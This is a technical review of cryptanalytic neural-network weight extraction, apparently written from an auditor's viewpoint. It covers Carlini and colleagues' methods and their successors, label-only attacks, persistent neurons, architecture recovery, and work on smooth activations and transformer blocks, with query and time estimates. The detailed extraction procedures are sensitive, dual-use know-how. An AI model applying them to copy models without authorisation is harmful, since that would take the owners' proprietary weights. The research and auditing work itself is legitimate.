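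An auditor could not have calculated the errors that Carlini and colleagues report, because the calculations require the original weights. The researchers matched the extracted weights with the originals and worked out how far the differences could spread through the layers. For some small networks, they could also use an optimisation program to search for the worst-case difference between the two versions. An auditor can only compare outputs on sample inputs. Carlini and colleagues did this too, testing a billion random inputs per network in under an hour. At ten queries a second, the same test would take an auditor more than three years.

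### Why computing time was the obstacle

In 2020 the number of queries was manageable even for networks with several hidden layers, but the computing time was not, because Carlini and colleagues had to search through every combination of signs in a layer. The number of combinations doubled with every added neuron. They could test all of them against the same set of critical points, so the number of queries grew only in proportion to the layer's width.

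*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the search for neurons' signs in the second layer of a small network takes about 36 hours with 25 neurons and about two months with 30. The neuron wiggle, the polynomial-time method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, finds the same signs in five seconds with 25 neurons and seven seconds with 30.

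Canales-Martínez and colleagues demonstrated sign recovery on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 1,249,802 parameters. They used faster, purely algebraic methods for the first two hidden layers and the last one. In each of the first two, they found all 256 signs with 257 queries in about 16 seconds.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimated a total time of about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores. They projected this from the average time per neuron, 234 seconds, assuming that each core handles one neuron of a layer. A single core would need about five and a half days to apply the wiggle to all 2,048 neurons. The wiggle initially got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong. All ten were low-confidence results, and the researchers expected that testing more critical points would correct them.

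However, they took the signatures of the 1.2-million-parameter network as already known and recovered only one bit for each of its 2,048 neurons, so they did not extract the whole network. They left open whether anyone could obtain the signatures of such a network.

### Where the time really went

Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 method for signatures with the neuron wiggle in a single program and found that recovering signatures now took most of the time. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, recovering the third layer's signatures took 44 million queries and 19 hours, while recovering its signs took half a second. Their improved program extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, down from at least 150 minutes.

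Recovery took much longer in deeper networks and at deeper layers. Recovering the signatures of a second layer of 16 neurons took about 19 seconds on average when the network had two hidden layers, and 470 seconds when it had eight. In the eight-layer network, Foerster and colleagues had recovered six of the fourth layer's 16 neurons when they stopped after 36 hours, and they recovered none of the eighth layer's neurons in the same amount of time.

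Networks trained on a real task were harder to extract than those in earlier multi-layer tests, which were trained on random data. For a second layer of 64 neurons, recovering the signatures took 135 seconds in a network trained on random data, and 496 and 4,650 seconds in two digit classifiers. The classifiers had more weights close to zero and more neurons that were rarely active, so it was hard to find inputs that switched those neurons on or off. The models that an auditor would want to examine may therefore be harder to extract than the published records suggest.

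The two classifiers differed only in the random choices made during training, and the random choices made during extraction mattered too. Foerster and colleagues ran their program four times on the second layer of the network with three hidden layers. One run took 54 seconds and got every neuron right. The other three each took more than 1,000 seconds and got four, five and ten of the 16 neurons wrong. A single published time is therefore a poor guide to how long the next attempt will take. These times also exclude refining each layer's precision, a step that could take up to 33 times as long as finding the signatures. Foerster and colleagues argue that one can skip this step when lower precision is enough, or run it while work on the next layer begins.

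For some neurons, usually those whose weights closely resemble a neighbour's, the wiggle could not determine the sign with confidence, however many critical points Foerster and colleagues tested. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 128 neurons, reversing one sign in the second layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original to about 95%. Five reversed signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%. A single wrong sign also makes it impossible to recover the next layer's signatures, so Foerster and colleagues extracted the next layer once for every combination of the doubtful signs and kept the run that produced no errors. Ten doubtful neurons require 1,024 runs, so the search is again exponential, but only in the number of doubtful neurons.

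### From three layers to eight

Liu and colleagues recovered weights well past the third layer in a paper published at EUROCRYPT 2026, a cryptography conference. They argue that the 2020 method was incomplete as well as slow, and that its gaps become serious only in deep networks.

One gap is rank deficiency, a shortage of independent equations. In the fourth layer of the digit network with eight layers of 8 neurons, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution.

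Liu and colleagues found a way to use critical points that give too few equations to determine the weights. Each such point leaves a family of possible weights, and the true weights must belong to the family of every critical point of the same neuron. Suppose one point allows (1, 2 + t, 3 + t) and another allows (s, 2, 3), where t and s can be any numbers and the weights are known only up to an overall factor. The second point fixes the ratio of the last two weights at 2 to 3. The first family has that ratio only when t = 0, so the weights are (1, 2, 3). To avoid combining points from different neurons by accident, Liu and colleagues require more equations than unknowns. Combining points let them use at least 90% of the critical points in the layer they were extracting.

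The other gap is noise from deeper layers, whose neurons can also give repeated signatures whenever the same neurons are active in all the layers in between, because those layers then act as one fixed linear step. Liu and colleagues remove many of these false matches by following the neuron's crease and checking for bends that can't be explained by the part of the network extracted so far. They then discard groups of matching critical points that are unusually small or that also match many points known to be deeper.

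Their method was the first to carry out the whole extraction in polynomial time, because it combines two sign methods to avoid the exponential search. They also tested the combination on the same type of CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer. The wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, and the two methods together got them all right. This test again assumed that all preceding weights were known.

#### How complete the copies are

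Liu and colleagues recovered eight hidden layers from start to finish only in networks with 8 neurons per layer. With 16 neurons per layer, the extraction stopped at the seventh layer, where they obtained 12 of the 16 signatures, at low precision. They also tested the fourth to eighth layers of the 16-neuron networks separately, supplying the correct weights of all preceding layers each time, and recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in each.

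Even the extractions described as complete missed some weights. Liu and colleagues report recovering 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output of the narrow digit network, and 99.9% for the CIFAR-10 network. These percentages are high partly because most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In layers five to eight of the digit network, the share recovered was between 85% and 93%.

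For an auditor, a more useful measure is coverage, the share of inputs for which the output does not depend on any missing weight. Coverage was 75% for the digit network and 73% for the CIFAR-10 network. One missing weight can account for much of the lost coverage. For example, one in the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network was in use on 23% of inputs.

More queries would fill some of these holes but not all. Liu and colleagues call a weight unreachable if it affects the output, but only at inputs away from the critical points that could reveal it. The digit network had several unreachable weights. In tests with the preceding layers given, doubling the number of critical points raised its coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%. The network with 16 neurons per layer had none, and the same change raised its coverage from 71% to 80%.

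Liu and colleagues measured coverage on random points with every input between −1,000 and 1,000, and hardly any of those points look like a digit. Coverage is therefore not the share of ordinary pictures that the copy handles correctly. The copy could do better or worse on real pictures, and an auditor would have to measure that separately.

#### Wider networks

Greater width reduces noise from deeper layers but increases the computation needed to compare critical points. Liu and colleagues examined the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, starting from 100,000 critical points. Only three of the 189 groups of matching points came from deeper layers, but comparing the points with one another pushed the researchers' hardware to its limits. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main remaining obstacle to complete extraction.

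In September 2026, Abad and colleagues cited Liu and colleagues for reaching deeper networks than earlier work had. Abad and colleagues' own work is about precision, not network size or depth.

### Queries per weight and days of querying

The table below converts some of the published query counts into the time an auditor would need to query a system that someone else runs, at ten and at 1,000 queries a second. An auditor who sends one query at a time and waits a tenth of a second for each answer can make ten queries a second.

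| Network | Queries per weight | At 10 a second | At 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs; 40 and 20 neurons | 92 | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 784 inputs; 128 | 30 | 3.4 days | 49 minutes |
| 784 inputs; eight layers of 8 | 44,000 | 343 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,072 inputs; eight layers of 8 | 37,000 | 3 years | 11 days |

Among the 2020 networks, the number of queries per weight varies from 24 to 312 and is highest for the smallest network. The networks with 784 inputs have low ratios because nearly all their weights are in the first layer, where one critical point can reveal all 784 of a neuron's weights with a few queries per weight. Multiplying the number of weights in some other network by 30 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the queries needed to recover it.

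Networks of almost equal size can take very different numbers of queries. The 2020 network with 32 hidden neurons has 25,120 weights, and the CIFAR-10 network with eight narrow layers has 25,104. The second took about 1,500 times as many queries. Part of the difference arose because Liu and colleagues decided in advance to collect 3,000 critical points for each layer after the first. But Foerster and colleagues also found that the number of queries rose steeply with depth. They used 44 million queries on a third layer with only 272 parameters, which would take 51 days at ten queries a second.

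The published computing times depend on getting answers much faster than that. Liu and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 network on the same computer as their extraction program, averaging 13,000 queries a second. At that speed, the researcher's own calculations take most of the time. An auditor limited to ten queries a second would spend three years waiting for answers, far longer than the 19.5 hours of computing.

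## What changes when the system returns only a label?

All the extractions in the tables above relied on raw outputs, which many deployed classifiers never return. A bank's system may answer only "approve" or "refuse", and an image classifier only "dog" or "car". Researchers long thought that this was enough protection. In 2024 Chen and colleagues noted that the papers presenting the main raw-output methods all describe returning only labels as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction.

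*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that with K classes, a label holds at most log₂ K bits. That is one bit for a yes-or-no decision and 3.3 bits for ten classes, compared with 64 bits for each raw output. The raw-output methods find a critical point by detecting a change in the output's slope, but the label is usually the same on both sides of that point. An auditor can observe only where the label changes. This happens where two classes have equal scores, and normally no neuron switches on or off there.

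### Bends in the boundary

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024, presented at EUROCRYPT 2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found a way to locate some critical points from labels alone. They look for bends in the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the label switches. The boundary is flat as long as the same neurons stay active, because the network is linear there, and it bends where it meets a neuron's critical surface.

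The two-neuron network used earlier can serve as an example again. Suppose the system now answers "yes" whenever

3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 8 > 0.

Where both neurons are active, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is the line 11x₁ + 2x₂ = 5. Where only the second neuron is active, the boundary is the line 5x₁ + 5x₂ = 8. The two pieces meet at (0.2, 1.4), which lies on the first neuron's critical line, x₂ = 2x₁ + 1. Carlini and colleagues call such an input a dual point because it lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's critical surface.

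To find a dual point, where the decision boundary bends, the method starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary. A second boundary point nearby gives a direction, which the method follows in a straight line until the boundary turns away. The method also needs the tilt of the flat piece on each side of the bend. To measure it, the method changes one coordinate to step off the boundary, then adjusts another coordinate to return. On the line 11x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, a step of 0.01 in x₁ requires a step of −0.055 in x₂ to return, so the tilt is in the ratio 11 to 2.

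With raw outputs, the researcher could subtract the slopes (5, 5) from (11, 2) and get (6, −3), a multiple of the neuron's weights. Labels give only the ratios, 11 to 2 and 1 to 1. The first ratio fits both (11, 2) and (5.5, 1), and subtracting (5, 5) from these gives different answers. So one bend no longer determines a neuron's signature.

Two bends in the boundary are usually enough to determine a neuron's critical plane, at least in the first layer. With three inputs, the boundary is a folded surface, and each fold is a line within some neuron's critical plane. One line does not determine the plane, which could still rotate around it, but a second fold made by the same neuron elsewhere usually does. If the two folds run in the directions (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the neuron's total stays at zero along both, so its weights satisfy a₁ + 2a₂ = 0 and a₂ + a₃ = 0. The first equation alone leaves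 a₃ undetermined, but together they give the weights (2, −1, 1), up to an unknown factor.

To find which folds come from the same neuron, Carlini and colleagues test whether each pair lies in a common plane, which two arbitrary lines in space almost never do. About one pair in a million passes by accident, but checking the folds in groups of three removed these errors.

The researcher can recover deeper layers the same way after peeling off the earlier ones. Each neuron in a deeper layer requires more dual points, because inactive neurons in the previous layer hide some of its weights.

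### Signs from distances

The neuron wiggle, which finds signs from raw outputs, compares how strongly the output reacts on the two sides of a neuron's critical surface. Carlini and colleagues compare distances instead. From a dual point, they walk along the boundary in both directions, away from the fold, until a neuron in a later layer makes the boundary bend again. On the active side, the neuron passes its own change on to the later layers, so their totals change faster on average and one of them tends to reach zero sooner. The side with the shorter walk is therefore probably the active one. By a rough calculation, later neurons would change 1.4 times as fast on the active side, and the measured figure was about 1.2.

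Because any one comparison can be wrong, Carlini and colleagues take a majority vote over many dual points. If each comparison is right with probability ½ + δ, independently of the others, the vote has an error probability of at most α after

N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

comparisons. For 99% confidence, that means about 100 comparisons if 65% of them are right, and nearly 1,000 if only 55% are. Biswas and colleagues warn that the formula gives no protection against a systematic fault in the walks, which could produce a unanimous vote for the wrong sign.

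The last hidden layer has no later neurons to bend the decision boundary, so for that layer Carlini and colleagues measure the distance to the point where the label changes to a third class.

### What labels can never settle

Even a perfect extraction from labels alone determines less about the network than one from raw outputs, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no label. Chen and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition of functional equivalence to require only that the copy's output be close to c·f(x), where f(x) is the original network's output and c is a fixed positive number.

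Labels alone may not show an auditor how confident a model is. In the earlier example with cat, dog and fox, doubling the raw scores raises the probability of cat from 0.876 to 0.982, but the label is "cat" either way. A copy built only from labels can therefore reproduce every decision and still get the probabilities wrong.

Some neurons may also go undetected. Biswas and colleagues show that if a neuron adds equally to the scores of the two leading classes, the boundary between them does not bend where the neuron switches on or off. The method of Carlini and colleagues cannot recover a neuron that does not help shape any boundary. Such a neuron does not affect the model's decisions, but it could still matter to an auditor who wants to know what information the model computes internally.

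### From four neurons to 832

The first label-only method, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, also began with points on the decision boundary, but it had to guess the neurons' signs by trying combinations. By their own estimate, the number of queries grows in proportion to

d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε)

and the computing time in proportion to

n · 2^(n² + n + k),

where d is the number of inputs, n the number of neurons, k the number of hidden layers and ε the chosen precision. For four neurons in two hidden layers, the second expression comes to about 17 million. For ten neurons it is a number with 35 digits. (Carlini and colleagues describe the method's query count as polynomial, but the first formula doubles with every added neuron.)

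Chen and colleagues extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core, but according to Carlini and colleagues, these networks had no more than four neurons. Almost all the parameters must therefore have been weights between the inputs and the first layer. The method also handled only yes-or-no classifiers.

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a ten-class CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a fourth of 64, and 935,370 parameters in total. The network classified 52% of the test pictures correctly, which is typical for fully connected networks on this task. The earlier method would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps. They report that their method extracted all the parameters on a single server.

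In theory the method uses only labels, but the researchers took several shortcuts when they tested it, which they describe in the paper. They calculated the tilt of the boundary from the network's own formula, whereas an outsider would have to search for it with labels. When they attacked a layer, they assumed that they had already recovered all the earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time for sorting dual points by neuron, and they estimated that comparing a million of these points with one another would take weeks.

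### Neurons that are almost always active

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, a paper for the CRYPTO 2026 conference, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute even the method's theoretical efficiency. To find a neuron's dual points, a researcher needs some inputs that make it active and some that make it inactive. Carlini and colleagues assumed that a manageable number of queries would supply both for every neuron. Ito and colleagues call a neuron persistent if it is active on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs, and dead if it is inactive on all but such a fraction.

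To see how common these neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, five on handwritten digits and five on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The networks were good classifiers, with average accuracies of 94.7% on the digits and 84.8% on the clothing. When they were fed random inputs, the lowest probability of being active among the neurons in each layer fell exponentially with depth, as did the lowest probability of being inactive.

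They also checked which neurons a million dual points belonged to. In the tenth layer, a neuron's share of the dual points was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. This is the chance that the neuron is active on one of two random inputs and inactive on the other. For a neuron that is inactive on one input in a billion, that chance is about two in a billion, so a search will hardly ever come across it.

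Leaving a dead neuron out of the copy does little harm to the extraction, because the neuron outputs zero. A persistent neuron contributes to the next layer on almost every input, so if the copy lacks it, the calculations for that layer start from wrong values.

Ito and colleagues tested how missing a neuron affects recovery of the next layer by leaving one persistent neuron in the ninth layer unrecovered and then trying to recover the tenth. The estimated signatures at first improved with more dual points, but stopped improving before they matched the true ones. Each doubling of the network's width reduced the remaining error by a factor of about two to three, but an auditor cannot change the width of the network being audited.

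These results undermine the general claim that the number of queries stays polynomial as networks get deeper, because no number of queries will reveal the critical surface of a neuron that never switches. But they come from experiments on random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, so they do not prove that every deep network has such neurons or that no cleverer search could find them. They also do not contradict what Carlini and colleagues saw in a network with only four hidden layers, where some neurons rarely switched on but a large number of dual points eventually included them.

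#### Recovering a persistent neuron through the next layer

Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy they call cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron's ReLU almost never changes the neuron's value, so the neuron acts as a linear step that merges with the following layer. Suppose a persistent neuron outputs 2u + v + 5, where u and v come from the layer before. A neuron in the next layer then computes 3(2u + v + 5) + h − 20, where h is the output of an ordinary neuron. This simplifies to 6u + 3v + h − 5. With enough dual points of the next-layer neuron, the researcher can find the ratios 6 : 3 : 1, and the first two numbers give the persistent neuron's signature, (2, 1). The persistent neuron's bias becomes part of the next neuron's bias, and its sign no longer matters because the copy leaves out its ReLU.

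If a layer has several persistent neurons, an auditor can recover only mixtures of their weights. A copy built from suitable mixtures computes the same function as long as all these neurons stay active.

They tested this on digit classifiers with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer, whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons. In 30 repetitions for each size, the right number of persistent neurons was clear from the results, and the recovered weights spanned the same space as the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

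The resulting copy is wrong whenever a persistent neuron switches off or a dead one switches on. With n persistent and m dead neurons, it is right with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. For 13 persistent neurons, no dead ones and an ε of one in a billion, it would fail on at most 13 random inputs in a billion. A thief could ignore these failures, but an auditor searching for a backdoor could not, because a rare trigger might work by switching a neuron that otherwise never switches.

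Ito and colleagues call both their own method and the one it repairs "entirely theoretical", since both assume the researcher can locate dual points without error. In practice, rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and Ito and colleagues leave open whether the extraction would still work despite them. They suspect that persistent neurons cause the same problem for raw-output methods as for label-only ones, and that a similar remedy would work.

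### What the published program reads from inside the network

Biswas and colleagues examined the program that Carlini and colleagues had released and built their own experiments on it. They list six points at which the extraction uses information that no outsider has:

| Step | What the program reads |
|---|---|
| Detecting the decision boundary | The difference between the scores of the leading classes |
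| Refining points on the boundary | Exact gradients of the scores |
| Sorting dual points by neuron | The activations of hidden neurons |
| Starting on a deeper layer | The true weights of all earlier layers |
| Scaling and checking a signature | The neuron's true weights |
| Finding signs | The true weights and biases |

The program uses exact gradients and hidden activations partly for convenience, since it already contains a label-based alternative to the gradients and a slower way of sorting dual points that doesn't need the activations. Biswas and colleagues therefore distinguish between what is possible in principle and what someone has demonstrated from end to end. A step that reads gradients may well have a substitute that needs only labels. But showing that the whole extraction works on labels requires running it with all the substitutes in place, so that each layer inherits the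 errors of the layers before it. Their own experiments don't do this either, and they call these experiments "assisted extraction".

In one test, Biswas and colleagues removed the program's access to the score difference. The network had 256 hidden neurons in four layers, and they had trained it on artificial data. The program accepted signatures for 142 of the 256 neurons with the score difference and 24 without it. The two runs used different random searches, and Biswas and colleagues stress that the result does not prove recovery is impossible. But the program had the true weights of earlier layers in both runs, so even the run without the score difference did not rely on labels alone.

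In another test, 69% of the program's decisions about signs were correct when it could consult the true weights, but only 46% were correct when it had to use reconstructed weights, which is no better than chance. Every walk with reconstructed weights ended because it ran out of dual points, so having more of them might improve the results.

The finished copies in the sign test still agreed with the originals on 99.7% of the test inputs on average, even though about half of each copy's signs were wrong. After the extraction, Biswas and colleagues had trained the rest of each copy on the original's labels, and for these simple tasks that was enough to make up for the wrong signs. An auditor who only compared labels would not detect the errors.

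The errors became visible on a harder task. For a CIFAR-10 network of the same size as the one in the EUROCRYPT paper, the assisted program accepted 499 of 832 signatures, none of them in the last two hidden layers. The copy agreed with the original on 56.4% of images, compared with 50.3% for a copy made by distillation. A second network used Leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative totals to a hundredth of their size and so never hide a neuron's inputs completely. The program accepted 807 signatures (97%) for this network, partly because it could compare each candidate with the true weights. The copy still agreed with the original on only 58.3% of images, and about 54% of the signs were right, averaged over the layers. Biswas and colleagues had a limited computing budget, so these figures do not show the limit of the method.

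### Faster sorting, and a test on labels alone

Sorting dual points by neuron, which Carlini and colleagues left out of their timings, has since become much faster. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, noticed that a neuron's weights are always a combination of the two tilts on either side of a fold. Two folds therefore give four lists of numbers that are dependent if the folds come from the same neuron and normally independent if they don't. Checking four lists takes far less work than the original test, which for each pair of folds compares about twice as many lists as the layer has inputs.

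For wide layers, they estimate a neuron's direction from a single fold. They take one of the fold's two tilts and remove the part that points along the other. In a space with many dimensions, what remains is almost parallel to the neuron's weights, so they can match folds by comparing these estimates. This sorted 2,000 dual points in about a minute, while they estimate that the original test would have taken 847 hours.

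The saving made it practical to try part of the extraction without looking inside the network. The target was a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. This time the program used only labels to find the dual points, sort them and compute the signatures:

| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Computing time | Querying time at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
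| First | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 3 minutes | 24 days |
| Second | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | 6 years |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 15 years |

The last column converts the figures for an auditor who queries somebody else's system. Chen and colleagues stopped at 26 neurons in the third layer to keep the comparison with the older method manageable, since they estimated that the older method would have taken two months on the second layer alone. They also used labels to recover the convolutional layers of a small image classifier, which is a different kind of network.

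The same paper includes a run on a CIFAR-10 network that also has 832 neurons, but the program still read gradients from inside the network to find dual points. It recovered all 256 signatures in the first layer and 238 of the 256 in the second from 100,000 dual points, in about ten and a half hours. Chen and colleagues calculate that the first layer would have taken 94 years on their hardware with the original sorting test.

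Carlini and colleagues described reading the gradients as saving only a constant factor, but for an auditor that factor would be enormous. In the second layer of the small network, Chen and colleagues used about 300,000 dual points and some 6,000 queries for each, most of them to measure the tilt of the boundary along every input. A CIFAR-10 network has 48 times as many inputs, so each dual point should take roughly 290,000 queries. At that rate, 100,000 dual points would take about 29 billion queries, compared with 7 million in the run with gradients.

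In these papers, the only networks fully extracted from labels alone had at most four neurons. Those extractions date from 2024.

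## What keeps these methods from working on large deployed models?

Carlini and colleagues listed six assumptions in 2020 and expected later work to relax many of them. Researchers have since relaxed four, at least for small networks. Nearly every published extraction still relies on the other two, and neither holds for large language models.

| Assumption in 2020 | State in late 2026 | Large language models |
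|---|---|---|
| The researcher knows the architecture | Not needed for some small networks | Often secret |
| The researcher can send any real-valued input | Still needed | Accept text, divided into tokens |
| The system returns raw outputs | Labels are enough for some small networks | Usually return text, sometimes with probabilities |
| The network calculates in 64-bit precision | Still needed, with few exceptions | Usually calculate in 16-bit precision or less |
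| The network has one output number | Not needed; extra outputs improve accuracy | Compute a score for every token they know |
| All activation functions are ReLUs | Extended to many other functions | Mostly use smooth functions |

The method also relies on two conditions that the list leaves out. The layers have to be fully connected, or at least linear apart from their activation functions (the nonlinear functions that neurons apply to their totals), and the same input must always get exactly the same answer.

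### Unknown architecture

The 2020 method uses the width of each layer to decide which signatures to keep. Neurons in the target layer and in deeper layers both produce groups of matching critical points, but the groups from deeper layers are usually smaller. A researcher who knows that the target layer has 20 neurons therefore keeps the 20 largest groups, but without the width, the researcher doesn't know how many groups to keep.

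Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, find the number of neurons in a layer by trial. They guess one, then two, and so on, and run part of the extraction for each guess. If the layer has 10 neurons and the guess is 13, the recovered weights of each neuron in the next layer end in three zeros, because the three extra neurons don't exist. A guess of 10 or fewer produces no such zeros. A second test, part of finding the neurons' signs, compares the network's outputs at specially chosen inputs. Certain outputs are equal when the guess is right and differ when it is too low. This test only works if no layer is wider than the one before it.

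Shen and colleagues found the right architecture for every network they tested. The largest network they reported has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 54,912 weights. Extracting it took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes with the sign test, or 14 million queries and two and a half hours with the test for zeros. On a network with hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, the sign test needed no more queries and hardly any more time than an extraction with the architecture given. The test for zeros took about four times as many queries on that network, even though the researchers had supplied the correct signs.

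Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, which have more architectural details to recover. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture, so each neuron takes input from only one patch and all the neurons share the same weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, inferred the architecture from the pattern of the recovered weights. A neuron's weights are zero outside its patch, so the size of the patch gives the size of the kernel, and the smallest distance between patches gives how far the kernel moves at each step. On one network, this part used about 215,000 of the 1.5 million queries, and extracting the weights required those 215,000 anyway.

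Both methods assume that the researcher already knows what kind of network is being queried. Shen and colleagues look for the widths of a fully connected ReLU network, and Liu, Ma and colleagues look for the details of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. An auditor might get the architecture more easily by asking the provider, which may be willing to describe the model's layers even if it refuses to hand over the weights.

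### Smooth activation functions

Carlini and colleagues considered the use of ReLUs their only fundamental assumption. Their method also works in principle for other functions made of straight pieces, and in 2020 they could say that all leading models used ReLUs or such variants. Many language models now use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU is

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)).

SiLU is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero, with SiLU(10) = 9.9995 and SiLU(−10) = −0.0005. But it bends gradually around zero, so the network's output has no abrupt changes in slope to find.

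Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, use the fact that activation functions such as GELU and the sigmoid are almost straight outside a narrow region. They compare the nearly linear zones on either side of the bend and use higher-order derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. Their method also covers SiLU, SELU and others, and can identify the function when the researcher doesn't know it. For several of these functions, they found signatures easier to recover than for ReLUs. The assumption that Carlini and colleagues thought was fundamental is therefore unnecessary.

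Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2026) that this approach needs very exact numbers and may recover only some of the parameters. They recovered all the parameters of networks with smooth functions at much lower precision, but only for an unusual kind of service, which computes on private data using whole numbers in a limited range. When a total exceeds the range, it starts again from the other end, like a car's odometer. This causes a visible jump in the output, which doesn't happen in services that use ordinary arithmetic.

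Activation functions with a sharp bend or a jump are less of a problem. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers PReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a learned factor. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) add several more, including Leaky ReLU, and extract networks from raw outputs and from labels.

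### Convolutional, graph and recurrent networks

A convolution is linear, so one can write it as an ordinary weight matrix in which most entries are zero and the rest repeat. Carlini and colleagues mentioned this in 2020 but tested only fully connected networks. Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) used this to recover weights from labels in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Shared weights make recovery easier because many neurons give evidence about the same few numbers. The largest network they tested was LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s with about 60,000 parameters. The relative error of the recovered weights was at most 2^−17.75 (about one in 220,000).

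Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) also used only labels to extract convolutional networks from end to end. Their copies of several small digit and photograph classifiers matched the originals' labels on every input tested. Their method required knowing the architecture, and it worked only on networks that average neighbouring values. Many image classifiers instead take the largest value in each group, which adds creases where two values in a group are equal. Researchers have developed separate methods for these networks.

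Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and their answer for each item also depends on its neighbours. In *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extracted models with up to 10,660 parameters from the labels they output. The copies agreed with the originals on all 8,171 test items. The extraction took 48.68 million queries, about 4,600 for each parameter. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

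Extraction therefore now works on more than one type of network. But all these models are tiny by commercial standards, and none is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models.

### Attention layers

A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. The feed-forward blocks resemble the networks discussed so far. The attention layers let each token draw on the others. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model represents each one as a list of numbers, or vector. If these vectors are x₁, x₂ and so on, a simple attention layer computes for token i

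Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(xᵢ · M xⱼ),

where V and M are matrices of weights and the shares aᵢⱼ add up to one. The inputs determine the shares, and the layer then multiplies the shares by the inputs again. Its output is curved everywhere, even if every activation function in the model is a ReLU. The methods of the 2020 paper and its successors need regions where the whole network is linear, or nearly so, and attention leaves none.

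Recent work on transformers avoids this difficulty by studying a feed-forward block separately. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, assume that the researcher can send vectors of real numbers directly into one block and read its raw output. The block computes

g(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is GELU or SiLU. Instead of creases they use curvature. For any one output, the table of second derivatives (the Hessian) has the form Σⱼ cⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, where wⱼ is the list of weights going into neuron j, and the factor cⱼ depends on the output and the input point. Different outputs mix the same ingredients in different proportions. An optimisation program then searches for one set of directions that explains all the mixtures. It can't determine the sign of a direction, because wⱼ and −wⱼ give the same product.

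They tested this on small transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered the directions of the neurons' weights with an average alignment of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect and 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. This is far better than the average of about 0.1 for two random directions in this space, but crude compared with the extractions of ReLU networks. When they fixed these directions, fitted the block's other parameters to its outputs and put the result back into the classifier, it chose the same label as the original on more than 92% of pictures.

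The main obstacle for an auditor is access to the block. A customer who sends text or pictures can't choose the vectors that reach a block in the middle of the model, though Hasan and Vassilev mention that someone might be able to call one block on its own in services that split a model between several computers. Their method also takes 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs. The blocks they tested had 64 inputs. A block with 4,096 would take about 34 million queries for the same set of measurements, and a large model has dozens of blocks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers the gated blocks that many newer language models use, but also only in isolation. Neither paper recovers the weights of the attention layers, which an auditor would need to reconstruct the model.

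### Text has no small steps

All the methods described so far measure how the output changes when the input changes slightly. A language model turns each token into a fixed vector from a table, so a customer can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't move a hundredth of the way from one to the other. The number of possible texts is enormous, but their vectors are isolated points, and a customer can't measure the output between them.

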